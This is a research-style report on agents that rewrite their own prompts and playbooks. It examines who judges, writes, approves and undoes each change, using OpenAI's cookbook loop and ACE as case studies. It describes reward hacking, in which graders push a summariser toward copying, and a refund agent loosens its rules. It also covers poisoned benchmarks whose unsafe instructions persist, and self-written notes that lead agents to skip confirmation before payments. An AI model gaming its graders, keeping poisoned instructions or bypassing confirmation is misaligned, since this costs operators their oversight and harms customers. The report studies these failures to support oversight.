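# Automated Feedback and Human Oversight in Agents That Rewrite Their Own Rules

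## What the correction step is and who performs it

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. A customer-service agent, for instance, reads a message, looks up the order, issues a refund and writes back. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. Operators steer agents largely with lasting text or code kept outside the model: prompts, playbooks, stored memories, skills (saved procedures for a kind of task) and plain written rules. Together, these make up the agent's rule set.

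When an agent makes a mistake, the correction step is to decide what was wrong and change the rule set. A person can do this. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, recommends that the developer respond to every mistake by building a lasting fix into the prompts, tools and checks around the model. In a growing number of systems, a program does the correction instead. An automated judge scores the agent's work, a language model rewrites the rules based on the score, and the agent continues under the new rules. This loop can run without any person. Meaningful human control means, roughly, that the agent's behaviour responds to human reasons and can be traced back to a person who understands it. Whether the operator still has such control depends a good deal on who does what inside the loop.

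### One turn of the loop

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent has the rule "Refund unused items within 30 days of delivery." On day 34 a customer writes in about a leaking kettle, and the agent applies the rule and refuses a refund. The judge is a second language model (an LLM judge) with instructions to grade how well each conversation solved the customer's problem. It gives this one 2 out of 10 and comments that the agent ignored a defect. Another model call, the updater, takes in the old rule, the transcript and the grade, and writes a new rule that applies from the next customer on: "Refund unused items within 30 days of delivery, and defective items within 60."

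The shop is invented, but customer-service agents that process refunds are now ordinary. Amazon's cloud division sells them, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, put the update into one line. Without their time subscripts it reads:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

- θ is the rule set before the update, and θ′ the rule set after it. (Lin and colleagues let θ cover the model's own parameters as well. Here it means the rule set alone.)
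- τ is the record of what the agent did: what it saw, which actions it took and what came of them. In the shop this is the transcript, the order lookup and the refusal.
- r is the feedback. It can be a number, a written criticism or an event in the world, such as a customer disputing a charge.
- f is the procedure that turns these three into a new rule set. It stands for the correction step, whether a person, a program or some mixture of the two carries it out.

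Small errors matter because each edit affects the next one. After the next conversation, the rule set is θ″ = f(θ′, τ′, r′). The first edit affects this result directly, because f revises θ′, and indirectly, because the agent produced the record τ′ while following θ′. Once the shop's agent refunds every defective item within 60 days, no later transcript shows what would have happened if it had politely refused a refund on day 50, so the loop has little evidence for lowering the limit again.

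Lin and colleagues point out that parts of f can lie inside θ, so f can also change. If the updater's instructions are in a file that the updater can edit, the loop can change how it corrects itself as well as how it treats customers.

Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, tested whether capable models can improve their rules without r, by rereading and rewriting them. Over repeated rounds, models rewrote skills that experts had written, with no task, run or judgment to go on. Every model then did worse with the rewritten skills on every benchmark, and on one benchmark the average drop was 15 points after thirty rounds. The rewriting made each document more like what the model would have written from the topic alone, and the knowledge the model did not already have was lost first. For a shop, that would presumably be the odd local exceptions that somebody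 once had a reason to write down.

### What the feedback measures

Outcome-based feedback is a score or comment on the result of a task, regardless of the steps that led to it. Step feedback concerns the steps themselves, such as whether the agent looked up the delivery date or checked that the customer had bought the kettle. If two conversations both end with a refund and a happy customer, outcome-based feedback gives them the same score, even if the agent verified the purchase in only one of them.

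Outcomes are popular because they are easy to check, often by a program, but they give little information about what to repair. Zhao (2026) notes in *Predict Before You Modify* that aggregate scores can hide differences between failures that need different fixes. In the shop, a 2 out of 10 might mean that the rule was too strict, the agent misread the date or the customer was having a bad day, and only the first calls for a new rule.

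A loop that optimizes for outcomes can also go wrong while its scores rise. If the judge grades customer satisfaction, the updater can raise the grade by loosening the refund rule until everyone gets their money back. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It can happen without bad intent anywhere in the system because the procedure keeps whichever wording scores best.

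Something close to this has reportedly happened. Amla (2026), an executive at the technology services firm Kyndryl, describes a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy. A customer had persuaded it to give a refund, without hacking it, and then left a glowing public review. An IBM vice president, Suja Viswesan, described what looks like the same case, according to the trade outlet Digital Today. Both accounts are second-hand and give little detail, so they serve better as illustrations than as evidence of how often this occurs. A self-updating loop would make such a case worse in one respect, because it would write the wrong lesson into the rule set, where it would apply to every later customer.

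One defence is a deterministic check, a fixed test in code whose result a model cannot change by arguing. The shop could have a program reject any refund larger than the price paid, however persuasive the conversation. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of self-improving agents, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that such feedback is only as good as the coverage of its tests and the correctness of its reference answers. A check on the refund amount will not detect that the agent was rude or refunded the right sum to the wrong person.

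Developers use LLM judges to assess open-ended qualities like these. To assess the steps, they increasingly use judges that are themselves agents, which go through the record and gather evidence with tools. These agents cost more to run, and judging steps does not guarantee better feedback. Liu and colleagues cite the JETTS benchmark, on which LLM judges were competitive at ranking finished answers but worse than specially trained step-scoring models at guiding a search step by step. In the same tests, revising answers based on the judges' written criticism did not help.

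A careful scoring sheet that covers every step does not put the operator who wrote it back in the loop if a model applies it, because the model does the judging. Liu and colleagues make this point about benchmarks, where AI grading is not human feedback even if people wrote the rubric. In the shop, the manager who wrote the sheet has decided what should count as a good conversation, but may never learn what happened in any actual conversation.

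### Rules and weights

A loop can store what it learns in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets, or in a rule set outside the model, which can change without altering the model itself. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model from its "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, which other authors call a harness. They say that updates to the model are slower but produce more stable, long-term gains, while updates to the scaffold are faster and easier to reverse. Lin and colleagues go further and say that edits to text are reversible but nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights.

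Another advantage for an operator is that people can read the rule set. A manager can look at "defective items within 60" and object to it, which they could not do with a few billion altered model weights.

Changes to the rule set can also have large effects, though. Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, observes that an agent can get better at its job without a new model. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an open-source project separate from the similarly named blog post above, automatic changes to the harness raised a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, from 69.7 to 77.0 with the model unchanged. If edits to text and code can change performance that much, they can presumably change other behaviour too. An operator who tests the agent thoroughly only at each new model release could miss most of what changes.

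### From human ratings to written lessons

Early correction methods relied on human judges. In work from 2017, people compared short stretches of a system's behaviour, and researchers fitted a reward function to the comparisons so that a limited number of human judgments could guide a lot of training. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) applied the same idea to language. People ranked answers, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences and then scored answers during training in their place. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published the same year, reduced the human role further. People wrote a list of principles, the model criticised and revised its own answers by those principles, and training then used preferences generated by an AI. These methods all change the model's weights, whereas in Reflexion (2023) the weights stayed the same and the agent wrote down what had gone wrong after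 a failed attempt, keeping the note for its next one.

Much of the later work builds on that last move. Liu and colleagues list agents that extract guidance from successes as well as failures, memory systems that favour records that later proved useful, and harnesses that run regression tests (repeats of tasks the agent could already do) before they keep an edit. More recently, the evaluation metric has started to change as well. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, it evolves alongside the agent's skills, with trusted reference examples as an anchor. When the researchers removed those examples, they found that gains in the agent's skill do not necessarily show that the new metric is valid.

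Ren and colleagues describe self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) reports that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. Wen names feedback quality and the lack of independent validation among the main constraints. Both concern judging changes, which is now harder than writing a plausible new rule.

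### Four jobs

The correction step contains at least four separate jobs, and a person can lose some of them while keeping others. The phrase "human in the loop" is therefore too imprecise to establish whether an operator has kept control.

| Job | The question it settles | With a person | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the result | Did the conversation go well? | A supervisor reads and grades transcripts | An LLM judge grades every transcript |
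| Writing the change | What is the new wording? | The supervisor redrafts the refund rule | The updater redrafts it |
| Approving the change | Does the new wording take effect? | A manager accepts or rejects the draft | The draft goes live at once, or if it scores higher |
| Undoing the change | Does the old wording come back? | The manager restores last month's version | A program restores it when scores fall, or nothing does |

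The rest of this report identifies who does each of these jobs in each case. The combinations vary, in older systems as well as recent ones. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, wrote and modified its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on its user, who did much of the judging and undoing by interpreting the output and pruning unproductive rules by hand.

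Lin and colleagues divide the life of a self-evolving agent into five stages: Bootstrap (the initial set-up), Propose, Evaluate, Commit and Serve (the agent at work). Propose, Evaluate and Commit roughly correspond to writing, judging and approving, although Evaluate scores the proposed change, while the shop's judge scores a finished conversation. No stage covers undoing a change. Their definition of a self-evolving agent also requires it to decide when and what to change without a person's approval at each step. This excludes a loop in which a manager signs off every edit, so their analysis concerns systems whose operators have already given up the job of approving changes.

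In such systems, a rule such as "keep the version that scores higher" often replaces the manager. Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, examined how well this works across seven methods and six models, using more than ten million model calls. The candidates included helpful changes, but selection by score was no better than random at telling them from harmful ones because the evaluations were too noisy, and the errors accumulated from round to round. This is a serious problem for automated approval, and a manager who sees only the same noisy scores will hardly do better. But a manager can also read the new wording and ask whether the shop wants it.

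An oversight point is any place in the loop where a person can see, approve, block or undo a change. An approval gate is a stricter kind of oversight point, where a change waits until a person accepts it. If the shop's manager gets an email about each new refund rule after it has gone live, that is an oversight point but not an approval gate, because the rule already applies to customers even if the manager is on holiday and hasn't approved it.

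Restoring an earlier version of the rule set is called rollback. This is technically easy with text if somebody has kept the earlier versions and knows which one was sound. Rollback does not recover refunds the shop has already paid. It may not even remove the bad lesson, because later edits can build on the one the manager removes. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned the benchmark that a self-modifying coding agent used to evaluate itself. Later versions of the agent kept the unsafe instructions even when the process continued on clean benchmarks. Liu and colleagues conclude that reversing the original change is not enough, and that an operator also needs a record of which later versions depend on it.

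## A loop that rewrites its own prompt: OpenAI's design for drug documents

OpenAI's "cookbook" is a collection of worked examples with code that developers can copy. Staff of OpenAI and the consultancy Bain wrote one of these examples, *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025). They built a loop in which programs judge an agent's work, rewrite its prompt and put the new prompt into use. They aim to shift people's effort from detailed correction to high-level oversight. The example includes its code and the log of a run, so readers can compare the description with what the program does.

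### The agent and its four graders

The setting is a pharmaceutical company that has to prepare documents for a drug regulator. The test material is about 70 sections of *Sample CMC Section for Hyperpolarized Pyruvate (13C) Injection*, which UCSF shared as a template. It is the chemistry and manufacturing part of a successful application to the US Food and Drug Administration.

In the fuller version of the agent, one component summarises a section and a second checks the summary for compliance. If the check fails, the second component returns a message saying that someone needs to summarise the section manually. Kwatra and colleagues leave the compliance checker out of the automated loop to keep the example simple. The remaining summariser runs on GPT-5, and its only rules are a prompt of two short sentences telling it to produce a summary.

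Four graders score each summary from 0 to 1:

- **Chemical names (pass at 0.80).** A program finds which names from a fixed list occur in the section, then calculates the share that also occur, letter for letter, in the summary.
- **Length (pass at 0.85).** The target is 100 words. Summaries within 20 words of it get full marks, and each further word costs 0.01, so a summary passes at 65 to 135 words and scores zero from 220 words up.
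- **Similarity (pass at 0.85).** As OpenAI's *Graders* explains, this method turns both texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content) and measures how closely these point in the same direction. Here it compares the summary with the section itself.
- **LLM judge (pass at 0.85).** GPT-4.1 follows a written rubric and scores how well the summary preserves the section's important technical facts.

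In the automated loop, an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, takes the place of a human reviewer. It grades each summary and writes a criticism of any it fails. Kwatra and colleagues recommend an LLM judge for development, where it saves experts' time, and human feedback for production. They also show a manual method in which a person rates each summary, writes comments and clicks a button to get a better prompt, repeating this until more than 80% of the summaries get positive ratings. The automated loop could not have used those ratings, because OpenAI's evaluation platform offered no way for a program to retrieve them.

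The judge may not have received the summaries. The other graders read the summary from the data that the loop submits, but the judge's instructions refer to a different field, which according to OpenAI's documentation holds text that a model generates during the evaluation. This loop submits finished summaries and generates nothing during the evaluation, so the field may have been blank. The recipe includes only one comment from the judge, that the summary captures part of the essential information, which is too vague to show whether the judge had a summary to read.

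### How a lower score can win

A summary passes if at least three of the four graders pass it, or if the average score is at least 0.85. If it fails, the program sends the prompt, the section, the summary and the graders' complaints to another model call, which writes a new prompt. The new prompt takes effect at once, and the agent tries the same section again, up to three times in all. The printed run covers five sections, with v0 as the original prompt:

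| Section | Prompt | Average | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | v0 | 0.805 | 3.218 | Rejected |
| 7.1 | v1 | 0.720 | 2.881 | Rejected |
| 7.1 | v2 | 0.762 | 3.048 | Accepted |
| 7.2 | v2 | 0.612 | 2.450 | Rejected |
| 7.2 | v3 | 0.915 | 3.660 | Accepted |
| 3.2.P.2.1 | v3 | 0.684 | 2.736 | Rejected |
| 3.2.P.2.1 | v4 | 0.684 | 2.736 | Rejected |
| 3.2.P.2.1 | v5 | 0.920 | 3.680 | Accepted |
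| 3.2.P.2.2 | v5 | 0.737 | 2.950 | Accepted |
| 3.2.P.2.3 | v5 | 0.750 | 3.000 | Accepted |

In section 7.1, the program rejected the original prompt, v0, at a score of 0.805 but accepted v2 at 0.762. It later accepted v5 at 0.737 in a different section, though the two sections' texts may differ in difficulty.

None of these averages reached 0.85, so whether a summary passed depended on how many graders passed it. At most two graders can have passed v0's summary, and at least three must have passed v5's. Under the stated thresholds, three passing graders contribute at least 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 2.50 points. The total for v5 was 2.950, which leaves at most 0.45 for the fourth grader, a clear failure. The original prompt's total was 3.218, so if two graders failed its summary, they still gave it at least 0.61 on average. Under this rule, one bad failure did less harm than two milder ones, because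 the rule counts failures regardless of their size. In the extreme case, a summary could pass with an average of 0.625 and a zero from one grader.

The rule also doesn't specify which grader may fail. A summary that leaves out every chemical name could pass if it had the right length, resembled the source and got a passing score from the judge. A reviewer of drug documents would presumably not accept that summary. The developer could make the chemical check compulsory with a small change to the code, but someone has to decide that this check matters more than the others.

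People chose the 100-word target, the thresholds, the equal weights and the three-out-of-four rule. Together these determine which prompts the agent may run under, and the program applies them without human approval. Other criteria are possible. In an example from OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a team tests summaries of 1,000 transcripts and requires a score of at least 0.40 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, and at least 80% for coherence. ROUGE-L compares the output with reference summaries, so copying the source would not automatically get a top score.

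The meaning of a threshold also depends on the tool that produces the score. In *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) warns that similarity scores may differ between systems and advises developers to validate any LLM judge they recreate. An operator who copies a threshold of 0.85 into another tool may unknowingly set a different standard.

The recipe's own sample result, printed before the main run, has a problem of this kind. The chemical-name grader fails a summary at 0.50, and the other three pass it, at 0.80 for length, 0.91 for similarity and 0.80 from the judge. But the stated threshold for length and for the judge is 0.85, so both should have failed it. The program would accept the summary based on the printed flags but reject it under the stated thresholds, because only one grader would pass it and the average score is about 0.75.

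The sample probably comes from an earlier version of the code. Its summary is 80 words long, which should earn full marks under the printed length formula, but the score shown is 0.80, which matches a simpler formula without the 20-word tolerance. If the main log is just as old, the exact limit of 0.45 calculated above may not hold, but the explanation for the reversal still does.

### A summariser that may not summarise

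By v5, the prompt had grown from two short sentences into a long list of rules. The agent had to transcribe compound names exactly, give every measurement verbatim, and keep all headings, lists and numbering in their original order. It could not paraphrase, summarise, interpret, compress or omit anything. The output had to be concise but also "identical in informational content and structure to the input", so an agent that followed these rules would mostly reproduce the document.

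The graders could have pushed the prompt in this direction, though that is an inference from how they work and the recipe doesn't test it. A complete copy of a section contains every chemical name, so it scores 1.0 on the first check. It also matches the source exactly and leaves out no facts, so it would do well on the similarity check and with the judge. It would fail only the length check, and the acceptance rule allows that if it passes the other three. The last section's total of exactly 3.000 is consistent with three full scores and a zero for length, although other combinations also add up to 3.000. If this is what happened, it is reward hacking, because the scores reward copying the section instead of summarizing it.

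Besides the graders, the instructions to the rewriting model may also be part of the problem. They are fixed text written by people, and they ask for prompts that preserve all explicit information "without paraphrasing or omission". The rewriting model also got very little information about length. When a summary failed the length grader, the model was told only that the summary's length deviated too much from what was expected. It was not given the 100-word figure or told whether the summary was too long or too short.

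Two other runs in the recipe help separate these influences. One used GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a method that tries many prompts, reflects on the failures in words and keeps the best candidates. This run had the same four graders but not the fixed instructions, and it produced a prompt asking for a single paragraph of 45 to 70 words, which suggests that the graders alone do not force copying. The graders still affected the prompt, which tells the agent to treat "[1-13C]pyruvic acid" and "[1-13C]Pyruvic acid" as separate names and include both. That makes little sense except to satisfy a letter-for-letter check. The prompt's target of about 60 words would score 0.80 for length, just short of a pass, which is understandable because GEPA wasn't given the grader's target either.

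The other run kept the fixed instructions, started from a slightly different prompt and compared two models. It ended after two rewrites with a prompt that lets the agent leave out unnecessary details, so the instructions don't always lead to copying either. With one run of each kind, the most plausible explanation for v5 is that both pressures pushed in the same direction and their effects accumulated over five rewrites.

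That run also shows how a technical fault can get past the acceptance rule. On one section, v2 failed and no replacement was good enough. On the second attempt, the program timed out waiting for the graders, and the next line of the log shows v2 as having passed. The code reads whatever results exist at that point without checking that all four graders have finished.

Kwatra and colleagues acknowledge that their main loop risked fitting the prompt too closely to immediate grader feedback. They consider GEPA's prompt more robust because GEPA trained on one dataset and validated on another. In the code, however, the validation examples are the first tenth of the training data and are not removed from it. The best validation score rose only from 0.218 to 0.235.

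OpenAI's documentation on graders recommends a better test: comparing their scores with those of human experts. If a model has learned to exploit a grader, its output will score well with the grader but badly with the experts. The recipe includes no such comparison. Someone who writes these documents professionally would probably have noticed the problem with v5 within an afternoon.

### Where the description and the code disagree

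Kwatra and colleagues write that the loop continues until the score exceeds a target such as 0.8 or it reaches a limit such as ten attempts, at which point it alerts engineers that the prompt needs manual work. The code allows three attempts and alerts nobody. After a third failure, the model rewrites the prompt once more, and the program prints a message and uses the new version for the next section, although no grader has scored it. This didn't happen in the printed run, because every section passed within three attempts. In live use, though, a third failure would mean that the agent started its next document with an untested prompt.

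The text and the code also differ in how the final prompt is chosen. According to the text, the program restores the prompt with the highest total score across all sections. The code restores the prompt that passed most recently, whatever its score, and only prints which version had the highest total. The difference had no effect in the logged run because v5 was both the latest version to pass and the one with the highest total.

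Even the stated rule would be questionable, because a prompt's total score grows the more it is used. The program tried v5 on three sections, where it scored 9.630 points in total and averaged 0.802. It tried the original prompt on only one other section, where it averaged 0.805. Kwatra and colleagues conclude from the output that the self-evolving prompt worked, but the log is not enough evidence that v5 is better than the original.

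The third difference concerns rollback. Kwatra and colleagues keep a numbered list of prompts so that they can return to an earlier one after a regression, and they name the ability to roll back as one of the lessons of the run. The code has a revert function for this, but the loop never calls it. If an operator did, the function would delete every version after the restored one. Going back from v5 to v2 would erase v3, v4 and v5, and the next rewrite would become a new v3. Anyone who later looked up the prompt behind an old v3 summary could find the wrong text. The code that restores the final prompt handles this better because it adds the older text to the end of the list as a new version and deletes nothing.

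The list also gives a manager little help in understanding why a prompt changed. For each rewrite, the loop stores the new prompt, the time, and the section and summary that led to it, but not the grades or the complaints. It leaves the fields for evaluation records empty.

Kwatra and colleagues call the loop a simplified example. For real use, they advise guardrails on the attempts to improve the prompt, an alert to a person when a guardrail is triggered, and human approval of new prompts. The code includes none of these safeguards, so a developer who copies it has to add them. An approval step would fit easily between the rewriting step and the line that adds the new prompt to the list. Their sketch for continuous operation also lacks an approval step, and it checks for new data every 24 hours and restarts the loop.

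### OpenAI's loop of May 2026

The recipe still has its original date and no revision note, and the disagreements between its text and code remain. OpenAI seems to have moved on from it. The index of OpenAI's *Cookbook*, with entries up to late August 2026, includes other recipes from autumn 2025 but not this one, and a later list, OpenAI's *Optimization*, omits it too. Neither gives a reason. OpenAI is also shutting down the evaluation platform that the loop depends on. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evaluations became read-only on 31 October 2026, and the shutdown is scheduled for 30 November.

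A newer recipe, OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026), separates proposing a change from making it. Its agent acts as a financial analyst examining a fictional company for a possible buyer. The agent answers five questions, and the program records every step. A human expert and a language model then comment on the answers, and a model turns the comments into tests. An analysis tool, HALO, reads all of this, along with the agent's current prompt and settings, and writes a ranked list of proposed changes. A human developer or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then makes the changes.

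Human feedback is central to this design, although the example only simulates it with comments written into the code. Some comments make points an experienced analyst would notice, such as that two large customers belong to the same parent company and should count as one. But one comment wrongly tells the agent to report "rising burn", meaning that the company is spending its cash at an increasing rate. The company's files contain only a single figure, $2.9 million a month, which can't show a trend. The model that wrote the tests repeated the error, so the expected answer describes the burn as "material/rising". A mistaken comment can therefore become a lasting requirement, which is one reason OpenAI advises people to check the tests before relying on them.

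All five tests passed on the first run, but this is weak evidence because the model wrote them after reading the answers they scored. By default, the same model, GPT-5.5, does the analyst's work, comments on it, writes the tests, judges the answers and runs HALO's analysis, so a blind spot in one role may well recur in the others.

HALO still found a gap in the agent's deterministic citation check, which confirms that a cited file exists but not that it supports the claim. HALO's top three proposals were to check the finished documents for unsupported claims, to build in fixed rules for facts the agent must not get wrong, and to keep the five tests for later versions.

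The developer decides whether a person has to approve changes. OpenAI describes a loop with developer approval as a common starting point. As trust in the tests grows, the same system can open, merge and deploy changes automatically, with Codex checking at intervals for new proposals. OpenAI doesn't define how much trust is enough or what track record would justify it. The operator therefore has to decide when changes can go live without anyone reading them, just as it has to choose the thresholds in the 2025 recipe.

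## Playbooks that agents write for themselves: ACE

OpenAI's document loop replaced the whole prompt after each failure, and within five rewrites the prompt had become instructions for copying. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a loop that instead adds to its rule set in small pieces. The group is from Stanford University, the AI company SambaNova and UC Berkeley, and calls the method ACE. The rule set, called a "playbook", is a long list of short numbered lessons that the agent reads before each task. People can read it too, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this could let experts find and remove bad lessons, but the loop does not depend on such a review.

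### Three roles and a numbered list

ACE divides the work among three roles. In the main experiments, one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, plays all three under different instructions. The Generator attempts the task using the playbook. The Reflector reviews the record of the attempt, for up to five rounds, to identify what went wrong and what lesson follows. The Curator compares the lesson with the existing playbook and writes only what is missing. Ordinary code then inserts the new text.

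Each entry, or bullet, has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the Reflector has marked it helpful or harmful. ACE compares the bullets' embeddings and merges bullets that mean nearly the same thing. When the playbook reaches a length limit, ACE prunes old or little-used bullets.

An operator can have ACE build the playbook in advance from training tasks, in up to five passes, or let it grow while the agent works. If it grows during work, the agent answers each task with the current playbook, and ACE then uses that task to update it. In both cases, nobody approves a bullet before it takes effect. Removing a bullet is harder than adding one because the Curator's printed instructions allow only one operation, "ADD". A mistaken bullet stays until the merging or pruning code removes it. Zhang and colleagues note that this code can also filter out bullets whose counters mark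 them as harmful.

### From a wrong total to a stored rule

The instructions for the Reflector and the Curator include a worked example of how to produce a bullet. It is set in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for tasks such as payments, music and email. In the example, a user asks how much money they have sent to their roommates since 1 January.

1. The agent searches the descriptions of Venmo payments for words such as "rent" and "utilities", and arrives at 79. The correct total is 1,068.
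2. The Reflector, which also has the correct code, concludes that the agent should have looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. It draws a general lesson about taking identities from the right app.
3. The Curator finds nothing like this in the playbook. It writes a bullet for the section on strategies and hard rules: to identify relationships, always use the Phone app's contacts and never guess from transaction descriptions, name patterns or other indirect signs.
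4. The code gives the bullet an identifier and adds it to the playbook, where the agent will find it on later tasks.

An operator could understand that bullet at once, and might also notice that it is much broader than the failure behind it. One question about roommates has become a rule about all relationships, with an "always" and a "never". The rule works in AppWorld because the contacts there are reliable, but a manager at a company with an out-of-date contact list might prefer the agent to ask.

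The lesson also depended on knowing the right answer, because a total of 79 doesn't look wrong in itself. This is clearer in a second example from the Reflector's instructions, where the agent counts 10 playlists when there are 23. Its code runs without an error, and only the test report reveals the mistake.

### Context collapse

Zhang and colleagues chose small additions to avoid what they call context collapse, in which a model rewriting its whole memory suddenly compresses it into a short, much less useful summary. Their example comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that uses full rewrites. After 60 steps on AppWorld, its memory held 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 of an agent with no memory at all.

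That is a single case, but a comparison within ACE supports the same conclusion. ACE averaged 70.3 on AppWorld's normal tasks with small additions and 56.9 without them, not far above the unadapted agent's 53.3. In Chen's experiment, repeated rewriting lost expert knowledge in a similar way.

Collapse is at least easy to detect, since a deterministic check could reject any update that deletes more than, say, a tenth of the rule set. Such a check would miss bad bullets that accumulate one at a time.

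### Scores with and without correct answers

On average, ACE beat the other adaptation methods in the study by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on finance. Its gain over an agent with no playbook was larger. On AppWorld, that agent averaged 42.4 across normal and harder tasks, and ACE raised the average to 59.4 when the Reflector had the correct answers during training. When the Reflector had only signals such as whether the code ran, ACE still achieved most of that gain, averaging 57.2.

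Results on the finance tests were more mixed. In the FiNER test, the model labels items in company filings with one of 139 types, and a wrong label produces no error message. The Formula test requires calculations.

| DeepSeek-V3.1 | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Playbook built in advance, with answers | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| Playbook built in advance, without answers | 71.1 | 83.0 |
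| Playbook updated during work, with answers | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Playbook updated during work, without answers | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Without answers, ACE lost almost all of its gain on FiNER when it built the playbook in advance. When it updated the playbook during work, the agent did worse than with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues explain that misleading signals can pollute the playbook when reliable feedback is missing. ACE kept most of its gain on Formula, another finance benchmark, so finance itself doesn't explain the drop on FiNER.

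In the appendix, three other models also worked through FiNER with live updates and no answers, and all three finished above their unadapted scores, by 3.9 points (GPT-OSS-120B), 1.7 (GPT-5.1) and 1.1 (Llama 3.3 70B). Without answers, the benefit of the updates was small and unreliable, but they didn't always do harm. An operator would have trouble telling whether the updates were helping or harming, because someone with no correct answers to give the Reflector also has none for measuring the agent's accuracy.

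Zhang and colleagues also tested sabotage on FiNER by instructing a Reflector to give harmful advice at set intervals. Accuracy fell to 66.7 when the advice was harmful at every step, and to 76.1, 2.2 points below the clean run, when it was harmful at every fifth step. They fairly present this as robustness, but it also means that a playbook can regularly take in bad advice while its score stays well above the unadapted model's, so an operator who watches only the score would see no reason to inspect the playbook.

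### What an operator can do with a readable playbook

Zhang and colleagues write that readable contexts permit "selective unlearning", which means removing particular entries for privacy or legal reasons, or because an expert finds them wrong. They call this a direction for future work and did not test it.

The format helps because a domain expert can object to one bullet and delete it without changing the others, which is hard to do with a prompt that a model rewrites from top to bottom. Identifiers also allow some tracing. On FiNER, the Generator lists the bullets it found relevant to each answer, and the Reflector tags them as helpful, harmful or neutral. The Reflector is supposed to apply the same tags on AppWorld, but the answer format in the printed instructions has no field for them, so the counters may have recorded nothing there.

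*MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool for coding agents that extends tracing. After each run, a separate branch of the conversation checks every stored item and reports whether the agent violated it, whether it changed the agent's behavior, or whether it had no visible effect. In one example, a developer's stored rule requires amounts in whole cents, but the agent enters an order as 12.50 instead of 1250. The check flags the violation, and the developer makes the rule mandatory for the next run. A model still makes the judgment, but a person sees it and acts on it, which is a step ACE lacks.

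Length is a more ordinary obstacle. In a cost comparison on AppWorld, each model call took about 13,600 more input tokens with ACE than without it, which suggests a playbook of very roughly 10,000 words. The instruction files that developers keep for coding agents are far shorter, and people already struggle with those. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of them and found median lengths of about 340 to 540 words, depending on the coding tool. Most scored as difficult or fairly difficult to read, and the files grew through frequent small additions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes that developers rarely delete old instructions. A tighter length limit might barely reduce ACE's accuracy, which on FiNER was 78.6 with a maximum of 10,000 tokens and 78.3 with 100,000.

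ACE built an AppWorld playbook from 357 attempts in 9,517 seconds, or one attempt every 27 seconds on average. Having a person approve each update would make this much slower. If the playbook is built in advance, the person could instead read the finished version before the agent starts work, but this isn't possible when the playbook keeps growing as the agent works.

Later research has also moved away from the simple list. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, criticise ACE for bloating the playbook by adding entries without an overall view of it. In their system, one agent revises the method of learning and another applies it, storing the results as files and code. The system achieved an average relative improvement of 16.9% over earlier methods, with contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. An operator reviewing such a rule set may have to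 read both the lessons and the code that selects which ones the agent gets.

### When the wording doesn't show the effect

Even if an operator has time to read everything, the legibility argument holds only if the text explains what the agent does, and several experiments cast doubt on this.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the memories of four self-improving systems, using 13 models. These systems included Dynamic Cheatsheet, which inspired ACE, but not ACE itself. Performance usually dropped when they scrambled or replaced the records of past attempts, but often barely changed when they did the same to the written lessons. In one system that stores only lessons, removing them hurt performance, yet replacing their content with meaningless symbols made little difference. If ACE's bullets work like this,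 deleting a bad one might not change the agent's behaviour.

Notes that agents write for themselves can also make them less safe. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores for a simulated user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes about this and later faced high-stakes tasks, such as payment changes, in which they should have checked first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time without notes, but with notes the rate was 66 to 81% for Sonnet and 35 to 58% for Opus.

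A careful reader would have caught some of these notes. According to one, the user did not want the agent to ask before actions such as deletions, and it ended "Just proceed." Raters judged 93% of the notes broader than the user's instruction. But the ratings did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely, and Liang and colleagues conclude that "text-only audits of notes are not enough". Raw transcripts, which add nothing to what the user said, also raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10 and 60%. An operator would therefore have to test the agent with the note in place, including on tasks that look unrelated to the one that produced it.

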